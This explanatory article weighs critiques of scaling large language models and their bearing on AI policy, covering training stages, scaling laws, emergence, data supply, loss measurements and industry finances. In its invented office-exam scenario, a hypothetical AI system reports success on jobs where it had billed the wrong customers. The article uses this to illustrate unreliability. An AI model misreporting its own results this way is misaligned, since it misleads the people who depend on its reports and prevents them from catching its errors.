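# Critiques of scaling large language models, and their role in AI policy debates

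## What scaling means and what its critics deny

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that predicts the next piece of a text. Its developers can train it further to answer questions, reason and act. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Scaling means improving the models by making them bigger and training them on more text with more computing power. It has been the main strategy of the leading AI companies since about 2020. Various scientists doubt that it will lead to reliable systems or to general intelligence, and some of them have told legislators so. These critics do not all deny the same thing, and telling their positions apart requires knowing how a company makes a model.

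### How companies make a language model

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model is a neural network, a long sequence of arithmetic operations whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes the tokens so far and computes a probability for every possible next token. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, gives the example "Mary had a little", after which a good model puts most of the probability on "lamb". Predicting the next word also answers questions, because an unfinished sentence about which actress played Rose in *Titanic* has a most likely next word too.

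Training needs a measure of how bad the predictions are, and this measure is the loss. For a text of $T$ tokens it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}),$$

the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. If the model gave "lamb" 90%, the loss at that point is about 0.1. If it gave "lamb" 1%, the loss is about 4.6. The training program shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this across trillions of tokens. Nobody types in grammar or film casts. *RLP* (2025), a paper that proposes a change to this procedure, still describes next-token prediction as the standard objective, and credits it with producing structure of grammar and meaning that carries over to other tasks. Whether "meaning" is the right word there is something that several critics dispute.

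This first and broadest stage is pre-training. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that its larger model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token, and that it pre-trained this model on 33 trillion tokens. Engineers measure the computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of evidence published before December 2025, says the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP.

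The best source for the proportions between the stages is a smaller model, because the Allen Institute for AI published nearly everything about it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 32 billion parameters that took about 47 days to pre-train and about 9 days for everything after that, on a cluster of 1,024 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, this comes to $2.75 million. The figure covers one run of a recipe the team had already worked out and excludes most of the research behind it. Bengio and colleagues estimate that a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch.

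Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text but is not yet much of an assistant. Post-training turns it into one. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model questions with good answers and lower the same loss as in pre-training, summed over only the tokens of the answer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes whole answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) states the objective of supervised fine-tuning as the likelihood of the given answer and that of reinforcement learning as the expected reward. The reward may reflect which answers people prefer, or it may come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. With an automatic check, training can reinforce a solution that no human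 wrote down, which matters for the argument that language models only imitate.

In an account of its technology from the GPT-4 period, OpenAI described pre-training as "teaching it intelligence" and the rest of training as aligning the model with human values and preferences. That division no longer describes training well. Ettinger and colleagues report gains in their reasoning model at every post-training stage, and DeepSeek uses reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models in mathematics, coding and other fields, then trains a single model to imitate them all.

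Developers can also use computing power after training, while the model works on a question. The usual way to use this test-time compute is to have the model write out a chain of thought before it answers. Bengio and colleagues give a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answered immediately proposed a sugar cube. A reasoning model compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle with the clues and chose the coffee bean. More test-time compute can partly make up for a model's smaller size. In *DeepSeek-V4*, the smaller of the two models came close to the larger one on reasoning tasks when it had more test-time compute, but stayed behind on factual knowledge.

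Finally, companies give the model tools by wrapping it in software, often called a harness, that lets it search the web, run code, keep notes and try again after a failure. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that contains models, and a criticism that is right about one may be wrong about the other.

"Scaling" has a narrow sense (more pre-training) and a wide one (more computing power at every stage). The difference between the two has grown. Bengio and colleagues found that gains in 2025 came increasingly from post-training and test-time compute, although larger pre-training runs still helped. The Olmo models give a rough idea of the size of the effect. On the 2025 edition of AIME, a hard American school mathematics contest, OLMo 2 Instruct scored 0.9% and its successor Olmo 3.1 Think, which also has 32 billion parameters, scored 78.1%. The pre-training data changed too, so the comparison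 doesn't isolate the effect of the later stages. The boundary between the stages is also partly a convention. Ettinger and colleagues put worked reasoning into the last part of pre-training, and *RLP* moves reinforcement learning into pre-training.

### Three claims under one slogan

"Scaling is not enough" can mean any of the following.

- The pre-training claim: more pre-training alone will not produce general intelligence.
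- The dead-end claim: no system built on a language model will produce it, even with reinforcement learning, test-time compute and tools.
- The reliability claim: such systems may become very capable, but they will go on making mistakes too often, or too unpredictably, for people to depend on them.

The dead-end claim implies the pre-training claim, but the reverse does not hold. People often argue publicly for the weaker pre-training claim and then conclude the stronger one. Short quotations make this mistake easy. Yann LeCun said before he left Meta, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." Read strictly, the word "just" limits him to the pre-training claim, but his plan to replace the architecture shows that he means more. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that the field is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers", which commits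 him only to the pre-training claim. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes both remarks but finds little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working.

An invented case shows how much the claims differ. Suppose a company asks its critics to set an exam that they agree beforehand only a general intelligence could pass. They devise a hundred week-long office jobs in made-up industries, so that no training text covers them, and set the pass mark at 90. The company tries three base models, each ten times the size of the last, and they complete 3, 4 and 4 jobs. It then trains the middle model with reinforcement learning and gives it tools and several hours of computing per job, and this system completes 93. In two of the seven failures, it reports success after billing the wrong customers, and nothing about those jobs had marked them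 as risky.

This system shows that the dead-end claim is false, since the claim was that no such system could do this. It does not refute the pre-training claim, because bigger base models barely improved; that would take a base model that passes without further training. Nor does it refute the reliability claim, because an employer still could not leave it to handle the invoices unsupervised. Refuting that claim would take a long record of very few errors, which one success cannot provide.

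Real results are messier, mainly because critics and companies seldom agree on the exam in advance.

### Robustness is not general intelligence

The reliability claim concerns a different property from the other two. Bengio and colleagues' glossary defines reliability as consistently performing the intended function under the conditions a system was designed for, and robustness as behaving safely across a wide range of circumstances, including deliberate attack. General intelligence is about how many kinds of problem a system can handle. A pocket calculator is reliable but can only do arithmetic. People can handle many kinds of problem but often make mistakes, though their colleagues usually have some idea of which mistakes to expect.

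Language models have uneven abilities, which researchers call jagged. In 2025 the best systems reached gold-medal level on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, while systems of the same period miscounted objects in pictures, and a pop-up advertisement could derail an agent mid-task. Individual examples of failure like these soon become outdated.

Measurements by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, separate the two properties better. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In the 2025 figures that Bengio and colleagues cite, the best systems had a time horizon on software tasks of just over two hours at 50% success, but only 25 minutes at 80%. By May 2026 the 80% figure for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and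 6 minutes. That is a large gain in capability, but by definition the model still fails one in five tasks at that time horizon, so a hospital or a bank cannot use the figure to judge whether failures will ever become rare enough.

### Whether AGI is close depends on the definition

The first two claims also need a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and those in use differ widely. OpenAI's charter, which METR dates to 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of AI experts and people with a strong forecasting record, sets a stricter test.

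| | OpenAI's charter | Forecasting Research Institute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which work | Most economically valuable work | Every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Whom the system must beat | Humans, with no level given | A professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 performance |
| On how many tasks | Not stated | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job |
| At what cost | No limit | At most five times the cost of human labour |

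A system that beats ordinary workers at jobs making up 60% of the economy by value, but loses to the best tenth of tax lawyers, would be AGI under the charter but fail the survey's test. A system confined to a computer could pass the survey's test but fall short of the charter's definition, which does not exclude physical work, if nursing, building and farming make up enough of what counts as valuable.

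The forecasts differ accordingly. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in 2026 that he was "70 to 80% there" and expected AGI, still jagged, within a couple of years. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI had already arrived, but he meant an agent that could create a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. R&D World reported both remarks alongside Gary Marcus's view that the whole premise is mistaken. In the institute's survey of April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if they do. Together, these estimates imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

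Brockman and the panel could both be right, since he accepts an unevenness that the survey's definition largely rules out. The panel may have underestimated the pace of progress. Its experts expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and Mythos came close to that before the survey closed.

How separate the three claims are also depends on how AGI is defined. The survey's definition requires outperforming a top professional on nine tasks in ten, which takes a good deal of reliability, so permanent unreliability would probably be enough to make the dead-end claim true. Under a looser definition, a system could be AGI and still be too unreliable to run a payroll.

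### The parties

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and their rivals are betting that more computing power, used at every stage of training and use, will bring language models to AGI or close to it. Their spending on reinforcement learning suggests that they no longer rely on pre-training alone, though Brockman maintains that better pre-training makes every later step easier. The current dispute is therefore mostly about the dead-end and reliability claims.

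Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, regards language models as flawed imitators and wants hybrid systems that also use explicit rules. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, argues that a model trained only on the form of language does not learn its meaning. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist and the founder of AMI Labs, wants machines that learn how the world behaves from video and other observation. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that an intelligent system must learn from the consequences of its own actions. François Chollet, who devised the ARC puzzles for testing AI, measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, stress how slowly capability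 on tests leads to dependable use.

These critics do not share a school of thought. Sutton is best known for an essay arguing that general methods with a lot of computing power beat knowledge that researchers build in by hand, which is nearly the opposite of Marcus's remedy. But he has publicly praised Marcus for arguing "again and again, for the limitations of LLMs".

### What lawmakers need to know

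Three decisions that legislators face depend on this dispute, including how urgently they need to make rules. If the claim that scaling is a dead end is right, they have more time to write good rules. If it is wrong and progress is fast, they may have to regulate very powerful systems before the evidence is complete. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma, in which acting early can lock in measures that do not work and waiting can leave people unprotected.

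The dispute also affects what the rules should cover. The reliability claim supports rules for products already on sale and for the hospitals and banks that use them, whether or not AGI ever arrives, while fear of much more capable systems supports rules for the few companies with the largest training runs. A law that identifies those companies by training compute assumes that training compute is a fair guide to what a system can do. That assumption gets harder to defend as more of the improvement comes from computing done when the system is used.

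The remaining decision is whose account of the technology to trust. The companies know the most about it but also have the largest commercial interest in it. Some of the critics have commercial interests too. LeCun is building an alternative, and Marcus once sold an AI company to Uber. Outsiders have limited ability to check either side's claims because few developers publish their training data and methods as fully as the Allen Institute does.

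## The case that more scale is enough, and whether its returns are shrinking

Outsiders can check part of the companies' case because it began in published research. The case draws on the history of which methods have succeeded in AI, and on formulas that relate a model's loss to its size, the amount of text it is trained on and the computing power used to train it. These formulas have held over a very wide range of scales. Most of the debate is about how much a lower loss is worth and what it costs to achieve.

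### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton made the historical argument for scale in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He wrote that seventy years of AI research show that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Many computer chess researchers tried to program a human understanding of the game, but IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 mainly by searching an enormous number of positions. About twenty years later, programs succeeded at Go by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

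Each time, Sutton saw that building in knowledge helped at first and pleased the researchers, then progress stalled, and the breakthrough came from people who had relied on more computation. He argues that this happens because computing power keeps getting cheaper, so a method that can use more of it will eventually overtake one that depends on what researchers write down.

Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" relies on selected cases, and they are less clear-cut examples of computing power beating human knowledge than it suggests. Deep Blue also contained a great deal of chess knowledge that grandmasters had helped to tune. Sutton was not writing about language models, which he later came to doubt. They fit his lesson in that nobody programs the grammar, but they learn from text that people wrote. The essay gives a reason to bet on methods that can use more computing power, but no estimate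 of how much progress a given amount will bring. The companies got their estimates from other sources.

### The scaling laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, trained many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and measured the loss on text they had held back. The loss fell along a power law, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and some of the trends held across seven powers of ten. The exact shape of the network mattered little. For a developer who spends training compute $C$ efficiently, they found

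$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{0.05},$$

where $C_0$ is a constant. A company can use such a curve for planning. It trains a series of small models, fits the line and reads off the loss of a model it has not yet paid for. *Scaling Laws*, an online chapter on the subject, describes companies committing a year of a computing cluster's time on that basis.

Kaplan and colleagues also advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on bigger models, with only modest increases in text. That advice was wrong. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and fitted a formula with separate terms for size and data:

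$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

- $E$ is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, because text is not fully predictable. Nobody can know which city comes after "I was born in". The fitted value is 1.69.
- $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the extra loss that comes from having only $N$ parameters. Here $A$ is 406.4 and $\alpha$ is 0.34, so this term shrinks as the model grows.
- $B/D^{\beta}$ is the extra loss that comes from training on only $D$ tokens, with $B$ at 410.7 and $\beta$ at 0.28.

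Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes roughly $6ND$ operations, so on a fixed compute budget a bigger model must be trained on less text. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The loss formula gives 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than 7 points above Gopher. Developers had been training their models on too little text, which accounted for some of the apparently weak returns to size.

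The constants are less certain than their decimal places imply. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data from the original paper's graphs and got a floor of about 1.82 and a $\beta$ of 0.37, though the same form of equation still fit the data.

The strongest evidence for scaling as a strategy is the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion a year later. OpenAI did not publish the size of GPT-4, but its 2023 technical report says that the company accurately predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published in November 2026, GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples, GPT-3.5 could hold a conversation,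 and GPT-4 could make productive use of a chain of thought. On MMLU, GPT-3 scored 44%, GPT-3.5 scored 70% and GPT-4 scored 86%. The GPT-4 report also found that the model's exam results were almost the same before and after training on human feedback, so at that time its exam ability came mostly from pre-training.

### What ten times the compute buys

The same formulas can be used to argue against the strategy. With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or 0.89, an 11% reduction. Halving the loss takes $2^{1/0.05} = 2^{20}$, or about a million, times the compute. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, used this arithmetic in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) to argue that the graphs that persuaded companies to spend billions show very poor returns, because the compute required rises with the twentieth power of the desired accuracy.

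However, Kaplan's formula has no floor below which loss cannot fall, and adding one changes the result. The table uses the Hoffmann formula, which includes such a floor, and starts from Chinchilla, increasing parameters and training text in equal proportion.

| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Loss | Fall in total loss | Fall in the part above the floor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.94 | – | – |
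| 10 | 1.86 | 4% | 29% |
| 100 | 1.81 | 6% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1.78 | 8% | 64% |

No amount of compute could halve the total loss here, because half of 1.94 is below the floor. Halving the part that training can remove takes about a hundred times the compute, far less than a million. But each further tenfold increase in compute removes less loss than the one before it, so Ord's basic point that returns diminish holds even on the proponents' own formula.

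Proponents reply that loss is a poor guide to usefulness, since small falls in it can bring large gains in ability. Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy to predict, such as the second half of a common word. Suppose one token in a hundred is hard, such as the result of a calculation, and a better model raises the probability of the right answer from 1% to 90%. The loss on that token falls from 4.6 to 0.1. The average over the passage falls by only 0.045, although the model has gone from nearly always wrong to usually right on the token the reader cares about.

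The loss has fallen by a similar amount between real models. On the text OpenAI uses for its main comparison, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, a difference of 0.08. Pachocki goes further. Nobody knows how low the floor is, but Pachocki expects that as models approach it, the loss will fall more slowly while each remaining gain brings a larger improvement in intelligence.

He may be right, but that expectation makes the loss curve hard to use as evidence, because either a steep or a shallow fall would count as progress. The curve also doesn't show which abilities to expect. Pachocki concedes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that particular abilities would appear at particular levels. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, as saying more bluntly that nobody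 on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which levels.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In two- and three-digit arithmetic, for instance, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about 13 billion parameters. Proponents of scaling could take this as a promise that the next model would have new abilities, and people worried about safety could see the same prospect as a threat.

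Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the suddenness of emergent abilities comes largely from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right 80% of the time, and the errors are independent, it succeeds in $0.80^{10}$ of cases, or 11%. At 95% accuracy per token, it succeeds in $0.95^{10}$, or 60%. Steady improvement in accuracy per token therefore appears as a leap on a graph of test scores.

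"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) tests whether apparent sudden jumps in ability come from how models are scored. In GPT-3's arithmetic results, the sharp rise became smooth when the measure was the number of wrong digits instead of whether the whole answer was right. With far more test questions, small models that had seemed to score zero scored slightly above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the apparent cases of emergence came from just two all-or-nothing scoring rules. The paper also produces "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks by using a harsh enough rule.

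This argument is convincing about the graphs, but the gains are still real for a user, who has no use for a sum with one wrong digit. It does improve the prospects for forecasting, because someone who tracks accuracy per token has a chance of predicting the leap. OpenAI did something similar for GPT-4 when it used models with at most a thousandth of the compute to predict success on a set of programming problems, although it left out the hardest ones.

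The same multiplication also works against the companies as answers get longer. At 95% accuracy per token, a hundred-token answer would be right only 0.6% of the time. Getting back to 60% would require 99.5% accuracy per token, a tenfold cut in the error rate for a tenfold longer answer. These figures exaggerate the difficulty, because real errors are not independent and a model that checks its work can correct some of them. Still, achieving each such cut through a larger pre-training run alone would be ruinously expensive.

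### Walls that did not appear

A limit projected from current methods can disappear when the methods change. In 2021, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released MATH, a set of competition math problems, and extrapolated from their results that a model would need about $10^{35}$ parameters to solve 40% of them. In June 2022, Google's Minerva solved 50% with 540 billion parameters.

Models passed other predicted limits almost as quickly. The economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT a D on one of his midterm exams in January 2023 and bet that no AI would reliably earn As on them before 2029. GPT-4 earned an A that March. In 2022, a year before GPT-4 appeared, Gary Marcus published the essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in *Nautilus*. In late 2024, a series of press reports said that scaling had stopped yielding gains, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that "there is no wall".

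This record is a reason to be cautious about naming a task that the next models will fail, but it is weaker evidence that scale alone removes obstacles. Google had trained Minerva further on scientific text and had it write out its reasoning, try each problem many times and choose the most common answer. With a single attempt, it solved about a third of the problems. Marcus has also not been entirely wrong. His essay was about reliability and reasoning as well as progress, and R&D World credits him with predicting that GPT-5 would be underwhelming. He also points to Llama 4, a Meta model that he says "fell off the curve". He says scaling laws are observations like Moore's Law, the old trend toward denser computer chips, "and Moore's Law ran out".

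That comparison is fair in that nobody has derived the scaling laws from anything that guarantees they will continue. But Moore's Law held for decades, and Llama 4 is better evidence of one company's difficulties than of a failure of the scaling laws, because a badly trained model can perform worse than those laws predict.

### The supply of text

The Hoffmann formula also implies that the amount of human writing in the world limits this kind of scaling. If the amount of training data, $D$, stops growing, the term $B/D^{\beta}$ stops shrinking, and a larger model can't reduce it.

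In the first version of *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to exhaust high-quality text before 2026. They revised this in 2024, after other researchers had shown that carefully filtered web pages work about as well as curated text and that models can be trained on the same text several times with little loss. Allowing for both findings, they estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If the trends of the time continued, the largest training sets would reach that size between 2026 and 2032.

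The larger DeepSeek-V4 model trained on 33 trillion tokens, about a ninth of the central estimate of 300 trillion. Hoffmann's results suggest training on about 20 tokens per parameter, so 300 trillion tokens would be enough for a model with 15 trillion parameters, which would take nearly $3 \times 10^{28}$ operations to train. That is more than two hundred times the $10^{26}$ operations that the largest runs had probably passed by the end of 2025. By this calculation, compute would be the tighter limit for some time. In practice, companies run short of text earlier, because they train smaller models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter to make them cheaper to run, and because good text on a given subject runs out before text in general.

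Ilya Sutskever went further at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, saying that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". He argued that computing power keeps growing but "we have but one internet", and he compared data to fossil fuel. In the same talk he discussed what might come next, including model-generated text and more computation when models are used. The remark carried weight with critics because he had done as much as anybody to make scaling work, but the words "as we know it" limit his prediction to the current method of pre-training.

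### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

At first, events seemed to support him. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, from the same month, noted that for a year the leading companies had released smaller models with surprisingly strong results, but no bigger ones that were dramatically better. Then in February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that many people found it disappointing. Josh You of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, told the magazine he believed OpenAI considered the model "a big disaster" because it thought the model was worse at coding than a smaller one from Anthropic.

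*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* argues that GPT-4.5 was on trend for a model with ten times GPT-4's compute, and loss figures published since then fit that view. GPT-4.5 has a loss of 0.876 on OpenAI's test set, against about 0.91 for GPT-4. That fall of just under 4% is what the Hoffmann formula gives for a tenfold increase in compute near Chinchilla's size. The agreement may be partly luck, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to different text. But it suggests that the scaling law held, and that the improvement it predicts from ten times the compute was no longer enough to impress people.

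Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, making it the first main GPT model to use less than its predecessor. Epoch AI's explanation was that reinforcement learning still took up a small part of the budget, so OpenAI could multiply it many times over on a smaller base model for less than the cost of another giant pre-training run. Epoch AI expected that saving to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5, though it allowed that shortages of good text and good training tasks might limit scaling sooner. It also warned that "training compute" is hard to define when a company can use one large model to write training text for another.

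A critic can fairly say that the largest pre-training run of its day disappointed and that its developer then spent less on the next one. This supports the pre-training claim, at least in the sense that another tenfold increase wasn't worth the money in 2025. It gives little support to the dead-end claim, because GPT-5 was also a language model and scored higher.

### Progress since 2025 on two measures

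Individual benchmarks wear out as models reach full marks, so Epoch AI combines many of them into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from the analysis of school exams. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a short guide, explains that it places models and benchmarks on a common scale, so that a model can have a score without having taken every test. In outline, a model of ability $C_m$ achieves on benchmark $b$ a result of

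$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b (C_m - D_b)}},$$

where $D_b$ is how hard the benchmark is and $a_b$ is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. A computer fits all these numbers at once to the published results. The scale is arbitrary in the way that degrees of temperature are, so only differences between scores mean anything.

Epoch AI gives GPT-5 a score of 150.0 in August 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro 155.1 that December and Claude Fable 5 162.5 in June 2026, a rise of about 15 points a year, with an uncertainty of around 3 points on each score. Growth was slower before 2024, and Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. In a later entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of notes on language models, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist interprets the data as showing that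 the pace of progress doubled once at each company, at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. On that reading, each company got one large benefit from the new kind of training, and outsiders should be cautious about extrapolating a series of accelerations from it.

The index shows no sign that progress has stalled. But it measures progress per year, and companies have been multiplying their spending from year to year, so it does not show that returns on that spending have held up. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay on Ramez Naam's website, cites work by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that attributes much of Anthropic's recent acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. The essay also casts doubt on whether the index reflects what models can do at work. Index-based estimates of how long a task a model can complete with 80% success are 33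 times the essay's estimate from OpenAI's internal records and 41 times its estimate from Google's.

The index also mixes every stage of training together. For pre-training alone one needs the loss of the base model, and companies had mostly kept that secret. OpenAI's post of November 2026 gave it for 13 models in the form of perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

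A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity, or loss, of 0.99, which corresponds to a perplexity of 2.7. GPT-4 had a loss of 0.91, or a perplexity of 2.5. By 2026, a model with a loss of about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1, was producing what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics.

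OpenAI measures this on its own internal code. According to *GPT 4.5*, notes on a discussion among OpenAI staff, it does so because the code is not on the internet, so a model cannot have memorised it during training.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, fitted two straight lines to the curve, which is nearly flat for most of the period. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little on this measure. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress between them came almost entirely from training done after pretraining.

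Anthropic responded with its own loss curve in a post by Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. The figures below come from *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the post by IT之家. The capability score in them is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index.

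| OpenAI model | Loss of the base model | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 had the best base model of the four but only the third-highest score. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale, scoring 130, 133 and 140 with almost identical losses. The companies' own data now show that the critics were right about pre-training in these years.

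The data for 2026 are better for the proponents. OpenAI's base models began to improve quickly again, which Pachocki attributes mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent to automation by AI. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a simpler explanation, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once, using a large stock of unused computing power. This fits well with Greg Brockman's statement that the new base model, code-named Spud, brought "maybe two years' worth of research" to fruition. If gw is right, OpenAI is catching up with an old trend, and its rapid improvement will slow once it has caught up. On either account, pre-training still had room to improve.

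The measurement has weaknesses. Mowshowitz reports a worry that OpenAI did not correct for a change in how its models split text into tokens. If a newer tokenizer makes longer tokens, each one holds more information, which raises the loss per token and would hide some of the progress after GPT-4. He also reports that Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. Recent models train on more code, so a test made of code could overstate their ability.

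Ivanov tested that last point on downloadable models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. He measured the log-perplexity of the base models behind 19 reasoning models, using web text, code and miscellaneous text written after the models' training data ended. The choice of text made little difference. He then fitted the capability score as a function of the base model's log-perplexity and the release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best downloadable models as a group. So roughly half of the progress was associated with better base models, and the other half (52%, with an interval of 35% to 75%) came from elsewhere. Ivanov cautions that the closed models of OpenAI and Anthropic may behave differently.

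The renewed fall in loss was seven times as steep as before, but by April 2026 it had not sped up gains in measured ability to a similar degree. OpenAI's best index score rose by about 15 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 Pro, and by about 18 points a year from then until GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, a difference within the index's margin of error. The benefits may have come later, as the biggest falls in loss did, or the index may not register them. Either way, the claim that small falls in loss bring large gains needs more support than a list of the newest model's impressive abilities.

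### Whether the returns can pay for the spending

Diminishing returns per operation need not hurt a company if computing gets cheaper or customers pay much more for a slightly better model. The financial critique of scaling is that this will not happen. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) restates a warning he first gave in August 2023. He argues that the companies all use similar techniques and data, so none can keep a lead for long. Competition then pushes prices down while each new model costs more to train, and businesses gain only so much from the models because they are unreliable. He concludes that profits will remain elusive.

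The figures on both sides are poor. Marcus writes that the Claude 5.5 family reportedly cost $10 billion to develop, citing a post on X. Kaplan has said that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than $10^{26}$ operations in training. A modern chip doing $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second would need about 70 million hours to do $10^{26}$ operations, which would cost around $140 million at $2 an hour. If the $10 billion figure is right, nearly all of it went to things other than the final training runs, such as experiments, failed attempts, staff and training tasks.

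Revenue figures are just as uncertain. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. Reuters, citing one source, put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion at the end of July. Both figures are unaudited, and both are annual rates, usually calculated by multiplying a recent month's revenue by twelve, so a company may not earn that much over a full year.

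The reported numbers, taken at face value, give a rough idea of when a company would lose money on a family of models. If the models earn revenue at a rate of $65 billion a year for six months before rivals match them, they bring in $32.5 billion. After recovering $10 billion in development costs, the company loses money only if running the models and all other expenses take more than about 70% of that revenue. That could easily happen, but it isn't obvious that it must. The result depends mostly on the cost of serving customers and how long a lead lasts, and the public figures are weakest on those two points.

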